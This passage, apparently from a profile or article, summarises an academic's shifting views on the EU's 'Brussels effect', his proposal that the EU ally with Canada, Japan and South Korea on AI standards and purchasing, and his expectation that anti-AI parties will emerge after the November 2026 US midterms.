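His view of how much influence European rules have abroad is less clear. In a *Guardian* article from May 2026, summarised in HEC Paris' *How the plastic bottle cap became a parable*, he argued that EU regulation had shaped how companies behave worldwide and that dismantling it would mainly benefit American interests. By November he was writing that the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries, had delivered far less than promised. He now recommends alliances with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, which face similar difficulties with AI, to set common standards and buy technology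 together.

Alemanno thinks the American midterm elections of November 2026, which weakened Trump, gave EU leaders an opportunity, but he isn't sure they have the courage to use it. He also expects anti-AI parties to emerge, uniting people who worry about jobs, the environment and their ability to think for themselves. Such parties would give voters a way to influence AI policy without answering a Commission consultation.
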